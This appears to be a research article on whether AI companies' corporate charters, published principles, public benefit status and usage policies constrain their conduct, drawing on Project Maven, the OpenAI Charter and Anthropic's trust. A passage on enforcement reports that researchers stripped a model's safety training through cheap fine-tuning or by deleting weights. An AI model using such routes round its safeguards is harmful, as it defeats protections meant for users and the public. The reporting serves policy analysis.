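# Whether corporate charters and usage policies constrain AI developers' conduct

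## What charters and usage policies are, and what counts as constraint

AI companies publish limits on what they will build, sell or allow. Some of these limits are in the legal documents that created the company, some are in statements of principle on its website, and some are in the terms that customers accept before they use a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all published such limits and since rewritten some of them. People disagree about whether the limits change what the companies do, and they often conflate documents with very different legal standing.

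### Five kinds of document

A company's charter, in the legal sense, is its certificate of incorporation, which it files with a state and which sets its purpose and its directors' powers. Most large American companies file in Delaware, where changing the certificate ordinarily requires a board resolution and then the votes of a majority of the outstanding stock, under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*. A certificate can require a larger majority, and if it demands a two-thirds vote for some action, only a two-thirds vote can remove that demand. Before Anthropic listed on the stock market, changing its certificate's provisions on the trust that elects part of its board required the approval of at least 75% of the directors and a set level of stockholder support, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post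 on the forum LessWrong by a writer who had obtained the filings from the state.

The OpenAI Charter, issued in April 2018, is a public statement of how OpenAI would pursue its mission, not a charter in this sense. Like Google's AI Principles of the same year, it has no legal force by itself. Management can edit published principles without a vote. Putting them in a more formal document does little to make them binding. Google included its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 stock market listing, but the motto was still not legally binding, as Ortutay noted in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026).

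A usage policy, also called an acceptable-use policy, is a set of contract terms on what customers may not do with a model. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared 30 developers' policies as of April 2024 and counted 127 different prohibitions. Anthropic's policy contained 69 of them, OpenAI's contained 46, and the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates contained six. All 30 policies banned illegal content, and seven explicitly prohibited weapons-related content. Sixteen forbade customers to use the model to build a competing service, so these policies protect the developer's market as well as the public. Developers make a usage policy binding by including it in the terms of service or, for downloadable models, the licence. A model card, the information sheet that accompanies a model, may also list unsuitable uses, but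 it is not an enforceable contract. Developers also set rules for which requests a model is trained to refuse, but these govern the model's behaviour rather than the customer's.

A large customer can negotiate its own terms. The resulting contract binds both sides and may tighten or loosen the usage policy for that customer. Outsiders rarely see these contracts. Klyman could not establish how much developers alter their policies in agreements with the cloud companies that resell their models, and found little evidence that those resellers enforce the developers' rules.

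A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The rules cover the developer's own conduct in building and releasing models. The developer writes and revises them, although laws passed since 2025 give some frameworks legal force.

| Document | Whom it binds | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
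| Certificate of incorporation | The company and its directors | The board plus a majority of the voting stock, or more if the certificate says so | Stockholders, in court; for a stated public benefit, only those above a minimum holding |
| Published principles | Nobody in law | The company's management | Nobody directly; staff, customers and the press can protest |
| Usage policy | Customers and users | The developer alone | The developer alone, by limiting or closing accounts or by suing |
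| Negotiated customer contract | The developer and that customer | Both parties, by agreement | Either party, in court |
| Safety framework | The developer, by its own promise; by law where a statute applies | The developer, within any statutory limits | The developer itself; a regulator where a statute applies |

A usage policy is a list of duties that a developer places on its users, though news reports often treat it as a promise by the developer. If a company's policy forbids some use and the company then agrees to sell for that use, it has broken no contract, because it wrote the rule and may waive it for one buyer or amend it for everyone. Klyman found that developers alone decide what is acceptable and seldom disclose how they enforce their decisions. The policies also shift liability from seller to user. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for instance, requires users to indemnify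 the company against third-party claims arising from their use of the models.

Enforcement is weakest for models that people download and run on their own machines, where the developer cannot monitor their use. It is also unclear whether copyright, on which the licences rest, covers models. Klyman nonetheless expects business customers to mostly comply, because their lawyers are cautious. A usage policy can therefore affect what customers do without constraining the company that wrote it.

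### Public benefit corporations in Delaware law

Anthropic and OpenAI have both adopted an uncommon legal form, the public benefit corporation, which puts a social purpose into the certificate of incorporation. Directors of an ordinary company must serve the shareholders and may not sacrifice profit for any other goal, as Yosifon explains in *Director Primacy to the Hilt in the Public Benefit Corporation* (2026). Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, the certificate must name at least one specific public benefit, and the directors must balance that benefit against the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of anyone the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic states its public benefit in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced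 AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

The duty to balance is loose. The stated benefit creates no duty to the people it is supposed to serve, so humanity has no claim against Anthropic's board. Under the statute's safe harbour, a director automatically satisfies the duty to balance if the director knows the relevant facts and has no personal stake in the outcome, and the decision is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Unless the certificate provides otherwise, a director with no conflict of interest who fails to strike the balance has not acted disloyally or in bad faith. This matters because disloyalty and bad faith are the main failings for which a Delaware company cannot excuse its directors from damages in advance.

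Reporting duties are light as well. At least every two years, the company must give its stockholders a statement of its objectives for the benefit, the standards by which it measures progress, the facts about that progress, and an assessment of it. The board chooses the objectives and the standards. The company need not publish the statement or hire an outside certifier unless its certificate or bylaws require it. Experts who spoke to Ortutay thought Anthropic's arrangements leave it wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

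Only stockholders who own, alone or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares on the day they file may sue to enforce the balance. For a company listed on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of stock, whichever is less. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, raising $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Its opening price of $111.50 a share briefly valued it above $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). At that price, 2% of the company was worth more than $40 billion, while $2 million bought about 18,000 shares, roughly a millionth of the company. A small fund or a well-financed campaign group could now meet the threshold, though anyone suing on the company's behalf must generally have held stock when the board made the disputed decision.

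Delaware's courts first ruled on the duties of public benefit corporation directors on 29 July 2026, in *Drakes Landing*. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026) describe the dispute in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. A private company needed capital, and a committee of its board negotiated a loan from two existing investors that would convert into stock and raise their holding from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued the committee, arguing among other things that it had not properly tested the market for a better offer. In an ordinary company, directors who sell control must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders. The judge held that directors of a public benefit corporation must balance interests instead, and dismissed the claims under the safe harbour.

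Simmerman and colleagues, whose law firm Anthropic lists on its registration statement, read the ruling as giving such boards "significant protection and flexibility". But the plaintiffs had complained about their own financial interests, so the ruling did not settle how a court would treat a stockholder who accused a board of neglecting the public benefit, although the directors could invoke the same safe harbour.

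A company can also revise its stated benefit. In 2020 Delaware cut the vote needed to become or stop being a public benefit corporation from two-thirds of the outstanding shares to a majority (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2020). Anthropic has already changed its wording once, from "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" in the 2021 certificate quoted by Willison (2026) to the long-term benefit of humanity in later versions. The new phrase is broader, and neither version bars the company from selling any particular product.

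Anthropic has added a Long-Term Benefit Trust to what the statute requires. The trust's five trustees have no financial stake in the company's performance, and it holds a special share that generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. That majority looks less secure in the details Ortutay reports. The trust elects three directors outright and other stockholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but a committee that the founders will probably control must consent. The founders also hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters. That would be enough for stockholder approval of an ordinary amendment, though the board would still have to propose it and the certificate may require more. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trustees cannot determine everyday decisions and must go to the effort of removing directors if they disagree with them.

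Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, object on behalf of investors that self-appointed people at both Anthropic and OpenAI can override them and decide how much profit to give up for the mission. If they are right, people at these companies can turn down profitable business, but nothing in the legal form obliges them to do so. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the form as giving its board "legal latitude", and Gadinis (2026) similarly writes in lecture slides that corporate form "confers discretion without directing its exercise".

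### Constraint as a changed decision

A rule constrains a company when it leads the company to make a different decision than it would have made without the rule. Compliance alone does not show constraint, because a developer with no interest in making missiles complies with its own ban on missiles without changing any decision. A rule can also constrain a company that only partly obeys it, as when a company drops half of a forbidden project because of the rule.

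The cases that matter are those in which a rule conflicts with business the company wants. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that for a public benefit corporation "the real test emerges if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". In a hypothetical case, a developer's usage policy forbids tracking people without their consent, and a police force offers the developer a large contract for software that does this.

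- The company refuses the business. If it wanted the contract and turned it down because of the rule, the rule constrained it fully.
- It grants an exemption, meaning negotiated terms that lift the restriction for this police force or for police forces in general. The public policy stays as it was. Any conditions that the company attaches, such as a ban on live facial recognition, are a partial constraint if the customer would not have had them otherwise.
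- It reads the rule narrowly. Its lawyers conclude, perhaps, that following a vehicle is not tracking a person. The words survive and cover less than readers supposed.
- It rewrites the rule, deleting the clause or replacing it with something softer, and then signs. The old rule may have cost it some months and some embarrassment.
- It breaks the rule, selling the software while the policy still forbids the use and no exemption exists.

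A developer that knowingly serves a use that its usage policy forbids has usually waived that rule, and only the customer could have been in breach of it. The developer has still acted against what it told the public. Whether that has legal consequences depends on other law, such as the rules against deceiving consumers.

### What a way out costs

A simple model shows why some rules give way and others do not. Let V be what the forbidden business is worth to the company. The company can obtain it by breaching the rule in secret, at an expected cost of p × L, where p is the chance of detection and L the loss that would follow. It can grant an exemption at cost E, which covers the bargaining and the anger of any staff who learn of it. A narrow reading belongs here too, as an exemption that the company does not admit to. Or it can rewrite the rule openly at cost R, which includes bad press,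 resignations and whatever votes the change requires. The rule holds only if

V < the smallest of (p × L), E and R.

The figures in the table are invented, in millions of dollars. In the starting case, the police contract is worth 200. A secret breach has a 40% chance of being detected and would cost 2,000 if it were, so its expected cost is 800.

| Invented case | Value of the business | Secret breach | Exemption | Rewriting | Result |
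|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 200 | 800 | 300 | 50 | The company rewrites the rule |
| Loss from breach ten times larger | 200 | 8,000 | 300 | 50 | The company rewrites the rule |
| Rewriting made difficult | 200 | 800 | 300 | 500 | The rule holds |
| Rewriting difficult, exemptions easy to hide | 200 | 800 | 90 | 500 | The company grants an exemption |
| Rewriting difficult, larger contract | 350 | 800 | 300 | 500 | The company grants an exemption |

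In the starting case, breaking the rule would cost the company four times what the contract is worth, but rewriting the rule costs only 50, so the company rewrites it. Multiplying the penalty for breach by ten has no effect, because the company would not have broken the rule anyway. Making the rule hard to rewrite does keep it in place, but only while exemptions stay expensive and the customer's offer stays below 300.

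Rewriting a rule has another advantage that the table leaves out, which is that the company pays for the rewrite once and can then serve every customer the old rule excluded. If each such contract were worth 30, one would not justify a rewrite costing 50, but two would. A company may therefore keep a rule when it considers these contracts one at a time, but rewrite it when it considers their combined value.

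The five documents have different weaknesses. A certificate of incorporation is hard to amend, but a phrase like "responsible development" doesn't forbid any identifiable sale, so the company can easily interpret it to suit itself. A usage policy can be quite specific about what it forbids, but the developer can change it quickly. A rule that was both specific and hard to change would be much stronger, and a company could write one into its certificate.

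The model treats a company as a single decision-maker that considers only money, which is a serious simplification. Founders or directors who believe in a rule may refuse to sign an exemption at any price, and E and R are then very high while those people keep their positions. The public benefit form matters mainly in such cases, because stockholders cannot easily sue directors who turn down money to keep a commitment. It does little to raise the cost of abandoning one. People outside the company cannot observe the costs directly. At best, they can tell which costs a given event raised or lowered.

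### Inferring constraint from the record

Many rules have never been tested by a serious offer to break them, so a clean record over ten years doesn't show that a rule is strong. The record would look the same if no customer had asked for what the rule forbids. The public benefit duty is largely untested in this way. Ortutay notes that the listed companies with this duty, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are all much smaller than Anthropic and OpenAI, so their history offers little guidance on what a board will do when trillions of dollars are at stake.

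A refusal can also mislead, because the company may not have wanted the business. The contract may have been unprofitable, likely to drive away engineers, or beyond what the technology could do, and citing a principle is more flattering than admitting any of these. The rule is more likely to be the real reason if the company bid for the work before the rule existed, if similar competitors without the rule took it, or if internal documents or sworn testimony from the time give the rule as the reason. A press statement issued afterwards is much weaker evidence, since the company chooses what to put in it.

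Secret exemptions make rules look stronger than they are. Klyman pointed out that commercial customers may have to accept custom restrictions that are not public, so the developer and its clients know what is permitted while regulators and everyone else may believe something different. He was writing about models whose public licences had no restrictions, but private terms can also hide permissions. An outsider who sees a strict policy and no known exceptions cannot tell whether the company has refused every customer who wanted one or has granted some privately. What is known about exemptions comes largely from leaks, lawsuits and occasional public disputes, which are unlikely to be a representative sample.

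The bias can also run the other way, because broken promises and deleted clauses get reported. A sales team that turns down an inquiry because the usage policy forbids it will probably tell nobody, and the customer has little reason to reveal what it wanted to do. Published cases therefore over-represent scandals and the few refusals that companies found it useful to announce. Comparing known failures with known successes would not show how often the rules hold, because nobody knows how many prohibited offers companies receive.

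## 2014–2020: The first published limits

### The terms of DeepMind's sale

Google bought DeepMind, a London company that wanted to build AGI, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. TIME reported in 2024 that DeepMind's leaders got Google to promise that their technology would never be used for military or surveillance purposes. TIME's 2025 interview *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* instead described the promise as covering military and weapons purposes, and did not mention surveillance. Google also agreed to set up an ethics and safety board. The companies did not publish these terms, and the public learned of the board through a leak.

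DeepMind may have given up money for these terms. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor, told The Guardian in 2017 that Google's offer was not the best financially, and that DeepMind accepted it partly because of the promised board. He said he had not been privy to the details of the negotiations.

One of Hodson's sources for *DeepMind and Google* (2019) said that the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale, putting DeepMind's core AGI technology under the board's control whenever it might be created. Another source told Hodson that all three DeepMind founders sat on the board. DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about the agreement. A signed contract would bind Google much more firmly than published principles could. But as Hodson describes it, the board's control covered AGI, which did not exist, and would not have reached the more ordinary software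 that Google could sell in the meantime.

Hassabis said in January 2016 that the board had convened and was mostly educating its members about the issues. DeepMind would not name the members. TIME reported that the board met only once and that Google's general AI Principles soon replaced it. DeepMind's managers then spent years seeking an independent legal structure, until Google called off the talks in 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. Hassabis told staff that a board mainly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work, Fudzilla (2021) reported. Google's cloud business later sold DeepMind's technology to militaries, and in 2025 TIME wrote that the pledge "is no more". Because the terms were secret, outsiders cannot tell when the pledge ended, or whether Google broke it or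 DeepMind's leaders agreed to drop it.

DeepMind made a more public promise about medical records in 2016, when co-founder Mustafa Suleyman wrote that patient data would never "be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". He appointed a panel of unpaid outsiders, free to speak publicly, to review the company's health work. In November 2018 Google announced that it was absorbing the health division, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. Hodson wrote that Suleyman's promise seemed broken. DeepMind replied that no contract had yet moved to Google and none would without the partner's consent.

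One panel member, Mike Bracken, had already resigned because he thought the panel was more window-dressing than oversight, according to people familiar with the event. They said Suleyman had scoffed when Bracken asked for members to have the powers of non-executive directors. DeepMind said it did not recall the incident. Julian Huppert, who led the panel, argued that its freedom to speak made it more radical than Bracken had expected. Members could criticise the company, but they had no vote on what Google did with the division.

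### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to interpret drone footage. Google contributed software that labelled what the footage showed, such as cars and people. In *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, a lawyer's account of military AI purchasing, Trope notes that such labels can help human operators identify, verify and select targets for drone strikes.

The news site Gizmodo revealed Google's involvement in March 2018. AI and Faith's *AI at Google* (2018) put the contract at $9 million, a small sum for a company of Google's size. But internal emails obtained by The Intercept that May showed that Google's sales staff expected revenue from this kind of work to grow from $15 million to $250 million a year.

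Employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, asking him to cancel the project at once and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported that the letter had more than 3,100 signatures by 4 April. *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2018) later put the count above 4,000.

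Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, defended the contract at a company meeting. She had assured employees that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. The letter's signatories replied that this ruled out only a narrow set of direct uses, and that once the software was delivered, the military could easily use it to help with those tasks. They also argued that the work would damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent.

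In May about a dozen employees resigned in protest, according to Gizmodo reporting that Fortune (2018) relayed. A few weeks later, Kelleher (2018) wrote of "dozens" in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. The lower figure seems safer because Gizmodo was following the resignations most closely. Around the start of June, Google said it would not renew the contract, according to *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons*, published the following week.

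Google did not cancel the work, however, and Trope thinks it probably could not have. The contract is not public, but defence contracts normally oblige a supplier to keep working during a dispute. The government also consults suppliers' performance records when it awards later contracts, so walking out would have hurt Google's chances of winning other federal business much more than letting the contract expire did.

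Google had no published rule against this work when it took the contract, so such a rule cannot explain the decision not to renew. The most likely cause is the staff protest. Management had defended the project until the letter and the resignations, and the sales emails suggest that it wanted the follow-on business.

### Google's AI Principles, clause by clause

Google published its AI Principles on 7 June 2018, about a week after the Maven decision, and called them "concrete standards" that would govern its research and affect its business decisions. They begin with seven objectives, including social benefit, safety, privacy and avoiding unfair bias. Google worded most of these as efforts, with terms such as "strive" and "seek to avoid". It made firmer promises about four kinds of application, which it said it would not design or deploy.

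The broadest of the four covers technologies that cause or are likely to cause "overall harm", but it works more as a cost-benefit test than as a ban. Google would still proceed despite a material risk of harm if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, and it would add suitable safety constraints. For example, if a border agency wanted software that finds smugglers but also exposes refugees to arrest, Google could accept or refuse the sale under this clause, depending on how much weight it gave to each effect.

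The weapons exclusion is more specific. It covers weapons and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or to "directly facilitate" their injury. A missile guidance system clearly falls under it, but Maven is harder to classify. Google could have argued that the software's principal purpose was to sort images, and that it did not "directly" facilitate injury because a human operator came between the label and any strike. An opponent could answer that selecting drone targets is an implementation that facilitates injury, whatever the software's original purpose. The published text does not resolve this, so Google could have kept the exclusion and still taken on similar work.

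Google excluded technologies that gather or use information for surveillance only if the surveillance violated "internationally accepted norms". It named no treaty, court or other authority that would identify those norms. Governments disagree about how much they may watch their own citizens, let alone foreigners, so a salesperson could not have settled a doubtful case by looking the norms up.

The last exclusion concerns technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The word "purpose" matters because a general image-search service has a lawful purpose even if one customer uses it to find dissidents. Opinions of the wording have varied with what people compared it to. Kelleher called the whole pledge vague in 2018, but when Google removed the exclusions in February 2025, NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins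 Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) described the human rights clause as "clear and bold".

One of the seven objectives affects how all four exclusions apply. Google said that in judging a harmful use, it would consider whether it was supplying general-purpose tools, integrating tools for a customer or developing a custom product. It was therefore likely to treat a standard cloud service more leniently than custom software, even if both did the same job. Irina Raicu, an ethicist quoted in Santa Clara University's *Google CEO* (2018), asked what responsibility a developer keeps after releasing a technology with both civilian and military uses. The Principles left that mostly to case-by-case judgement.

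Google never excluded military customers as such, and said it would keep working with governments and armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. In the three years after Maven, according to Trope, it won contracts to detect corrosion on Navy ships from drone imagery, support Air Force aircraft maintenance and supply cloud security to a Pentagon unit, as well as a share of a large CIA cloud contract. The corrosion work, like Maven, applied machine learning to drone imagery, but the military used the results differently.

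Google's own staff applied the Principles. In December 2018 Kent Walker, then its head of global affairs, described a review process with three levels: a team for initial assessments, a group of senior specialists, and a council of executives for the hardest cases. He reported more than 100 reviews and said Google was holding back a general-purpose facial recognition service until it had worked through the technical and policy questions. That is some evidence of constraint, because Google had the skills to build such a service and its competitors were already selling theirs. But Google chose which decisions to describe, and outsiders could not appeal any of them.

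In October 2018, Google withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it could not be sure that the work would accord with its AI Principles, and that parts of the contract required government certifications it did not have. It is unclear how much the Principles constrained Google's decision, because the public statement does not show how much each reason counted, and a company that lacks the certifications may well expect to lose anyway.

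### The OpenAI Charter

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, two months before Google's Principles. OpenAI was then a nonprofit laboratory with little to sell, and the Charter mainly describes how it would behave as AGI approached. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) described OpenAI as "all-in on AGI". The Charter does not list forbidden products or customers. The nearest equivalent is a promise to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power", but the Charter does not define "unduly".

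OpenAI also wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put another party's interests first, as a trustee must do for a beneficiary. A beneficiary can usually sue a trustee who fails to do this, but the Charter gave humanity no representative and no right to sue. The word "primary" also allows for other duties. OpenAI expected to need substantial resources, and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders, but not to avoid them entirely.

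The most unusual promise is the stop-and-assist clause. OpenAI said it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. OpenAI would settle the details with each rival separately, but its example of a trigger was a rival with a more than 50% chance of succeeding within two years.

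The clause is harder to test than the number in that example suggests. Suppose OpenAI's forecasters give a rival a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, while the rival's own staff say 40%. The Charter does not specify whose estimate counts. A high estimate is also not enough on its own, because the rival must be close to AGI before OpenAI is. If OpenAI gives itself a 65% chance over the same two years, it can conclude that nobody is ahead of it and that the promise does not apply.

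Other terms are just as open:

- OpenAI did not define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious", or name anyone outside the company to judge whether a rival qualified. People who founded a laboratory because they distrusted the others may never find one that does.
- The definition of AGI, systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", includes no test and no list of jobs.
- To "stop competing" could mean ending a training run, withdrawing products or simply not starting the next model. Assistance could mean staff, computing power, money or advice.
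- The rival would have to accept the help, and an agreement between competitors to stop competing could raise questions under antitrust law.
- The trigger itself is only what a "typical" condition "might be", so OpenAI could choose a different one when the time came.

Some of this vagueness is understandable, because nobody in 2018 knew which organisations would be close to AGI or what help they would need, and a precise rule could have obliged OpenAI to assist a reckless project on a technicality. But the people deciding whether the clause applied would be those with the most to lose if it did. They would also have to weigh the clause against another passage of the Charter, which committed OpenAI to staying at the "cutting edge of AI capabilities" on the grounds that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

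In 2019 OpenAI created OpenAI LP, a company that could take investment and pay investors a limited return. In the announcement, OpenAI restated the promise as a willingness to merge with a value-aligned organisation to avoid a race, even if investors received reduced payouts or none. This is weaker than a commitment to stop, since a merger needs terms that both sides accept. But the announcement also warned investors that the mission might cost them their returns, which would have made it harder for them to complain if OpenAI acted on the promise. The principles OpenAI published in April 2026 contain no equivalent of the clause, according to Demystify's *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026).

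In the Charter, OpenAI also committed to providing public goods, which in 2018 included publishing most of its research. It warned that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce this publishing in future, but attached no such warning to the stop-and-assist clause.

### Facial recognition and the police, 2020

Two years later, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft published far more specific limits. Over four days in June 2020, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd in Minneapolis, each company restricted its sales of facial recognition. Researchers had already shown that some commercial systems made more mistakes on darker-skinned faces, and civil liberties groups had campaigned against police use for years.

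| Company | Limit announced in June 2020 | Intended duration | Later developments |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | No more "general purpose" facial recognition or analysis software | Open-ended | Won a British government contract in 2023 that included face matching |
| Amazon | A moratorium on police use of its facial recognition technology | One year | Extended in May 2021 until further notice |
| Microsoft | No sales to police departments in the United States | Until a national law "grounded in human rights" governs the technology | Wrote the ban into its service terms; extended it in 2024 to OpenAI models sold through its cloud |

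Amazon's one-year moratorium on police use of its Rekognition software is the best evidence of constraint, because Amazon had police customers to lose. A sheriff's office in Oregon had used the software for several years and stopped after the announcement. Amazon exempted organisations that use it to find trafficking victims and missing children. The company said it hoped the year would give Congress time to pass suitable rules. When Congress had not done so, Amazon extended the moratorium, although it could have let it lapse without breaking its word.

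Microsoft gave up less. When its president, Brad Smith, announced the limit, he said the company was not selling facial recognition to American police departments anyway. He had said in 2019 that Microsoft turned down a California police force that wanted the technology in officers' cars and body cameras, so the company had refused at least one customer before it had a public rule. The ban did not mention federal agencies or police abroad. By making it conditional on a law, Microsoft also avoided deciding each year whether to renew it.

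The scope of IBM's 2020 promise on facial recognition depended on the words "general purpose". In 2023 IBM won a £54.7 million contract to develop a biometrics system for Britain's Home Office that would let police and immigration officers match photographs as well as fingerprints. Critics said this broke the promise. IBM replied that it still did not sell general-purpose facial recognition, and that the system could not process video and was not for mass surveillance. Both positions fit the wording, since IBM had given up one type of product and kept the right to build others to order, although many people in 2020 had understood it to be leaving the business.

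These limits were easier to check than those in the Principles or the Charter. Each named a technology, and Amazon's and Microsoft's also named the customer, so a police department's Rekognition account would have been clear evidence of a breach or an exemption. No comparable fact would show that Google had misjudged "overall harm" under its Principles.

### What the companies promised and what staff could win

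Google and OpenAI both presented their documents as guides to decisions. Google expected its Principles to affect its business and said it would adapt its approach as it learned. OpenAI wrote that its Charter would guide it throughout the development of AGI. Supporters of DeepMind's ethics board had hoped it would play a similar role, though Tallinn called such boards only "a partial solution". The philosopher Nick Bostrom told The Guardian that he could not think of another small group that had set up a mechanism to oversee how a large buyer used its inventions.

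Google's employees had shown by then that they could change a decision without any formal power, though they did not get everything they asked for. They wanted Maven cancelled immediately, but Google let the contract run out. They also wanted a rule that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Google instead ruled out technology whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people, which left most military work open. When employees asked for the rule to be enforced, Google gave the job of reviewing projects to its own executives.

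Staff pressure could weaken oversight as well. In March 2019 Google announced an outside council to advise it on applying the Principles. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one of its members, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Google dissolved the council about a week after announcing it and did not replace it with a similar outside body.

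Employees at one company could not deny the technology to the Pentagon. Maven continued with other suppliers, including the defence software company Palantir. The head of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit said in 2019 that 60 companies had applied for a recent AI project and that he did not consider the Maven dispute representative of Silicon Valley. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of Palantir, saw a "silver lining" in the dispute because it had forced the industry to admit that AI had military uses.

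The protest had worked partly because skilled engineers were hard to replace and could organise easily on internal forums that Google controlled. Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, told Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that the company had learned from the episode and cracked down on internal communication, shutting down its internal social network and many of its mailing lists.

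## 2020–2024: Usage policies for language models open to military customers

A language model can draft a sales email, summarise an intelligence report or help to plan an attack, so a developer cannot rule out harmful uses just by choosing which product to sell, and has to tell customers what they may do with it. After OpenAI began selling access to its GPT-3 model in 2020, it required software companies to submit their applications for advance review. According to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), it stopped making them wait for approval in October 2022. In November, three weeks before it released ChatGPT, it also dropped registration and began looking for violations with "a combination of automated and manual methods". From then on, OpenAI would usually learn of a forbidden use only after it had begun, if at all.

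### How developers enforce the rules

A typical policy bans content such as harassment or malware, and activities such as developing weapons or deciding who gets credit without human review. To enforce the policy, a developer that runs the model on its own servers can remove some material from the training data and train the model to refuse certain requests. Once the model is on sale, the developer can scan requests and answers with software filters and have staff review suspicious accounts. If it finds a violation, it can warn the customer, limit the number of requests or close the account.

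In January 2024, OpenAI closed an account after a political action committee supporting presidential candidate Dean Phillips used its model to build a chatbot that imitated him. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) gives this as an example of enforcement but also describes large gaps. Developers forbade customers to use models for unsupervised medical, legal or financial advice, but the models did not refuse requests for it. Using OpenAI's customisation service, researchers removed the safety training from a version of ChatGPT for less than a dollar. Closer monitoring would catch more misuse, but developers would have to read material that customers may consider confidential.

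Developers lose most of these tools when they release a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns a request into an answer, because people can then run it on their own machines. Users can also alter the weights, and researchers have disabled safety training by deleting 3% of them. When unofficial copies of Meta's Llama model spread in 2023, Meta sent takedown notices to sites hosting them, but it gave up as the copies multiplied and people contested the notices.

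### What thirty developers prohibited

Klyman's survey of 30 policies shows which prohibited uses developers named. He counted a prohibition only if a policy stated it in nearly the same words as the category, so he did not count a developer as banning weapons if its policy banned violence without mentioning weapons.

| Explicit prohibition | Policies, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Misinformation or disinformation | 26 |
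| Harassment or abuse | 26 |
| Violations of privacy | 21 |
| Discrimination | 21 |
| Harm to children, including sexual abuse material | 21 |
| Political content | 9 |
| Medical advice | 8 |
| Weapons | 7 |
| Surveillance | 7 |
| Plagiarism | 4 |

Klyman inferred from the prominence of misinformation that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to the severity of harm or their legal liability. That may be too harsh, since the policies' general bans on illegal content covered child sexual abuse material without naming it. Those bans might not cover weapons, because making weapons is often legal. The seven developers that named weapons were AI2, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI. Google did not name them, although its AI Principles still ruled out weapons work by Google itself.

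Developers that released their model weights banned an average of 24.5 uses, compared with 20 for those that did not, even though they had less power to enforce the bans. Many had adopted standard licences with long lists of restrictions. Klyman also suggested that a long list burdens these developers less, because they often cannot enforce it against individuals. The number of bans in a policy is therefore a poor measure of how much business the developer has given up.

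Klyman used transparency reports from 14 developers to examine how they enforced their policies. Ten gave some general details, eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven disclosed whether they explained their decisions to the users concerned. Google reported that it had taken no enforcement action under its policy for generative AI. Social media companies, by comparison, regularly publish reports on how they enforce their rules. The EU's AI Act required developers to disclose their policies to regulators and business customers but not to enforce them, while China required providers to act against illegal uses.

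At the end of 2024, Henderson and Lemley still knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its rules on responsible use. OpenAI had by then reported finding foreign influence operations on its systems, and its current policy offers appeals and promises "clear review processes". These are improvements on what Klyman found, but outsiders cannot learn from them how often OpenAI overlooks violations by valuable customers.

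### Whether a court would enforce the terms

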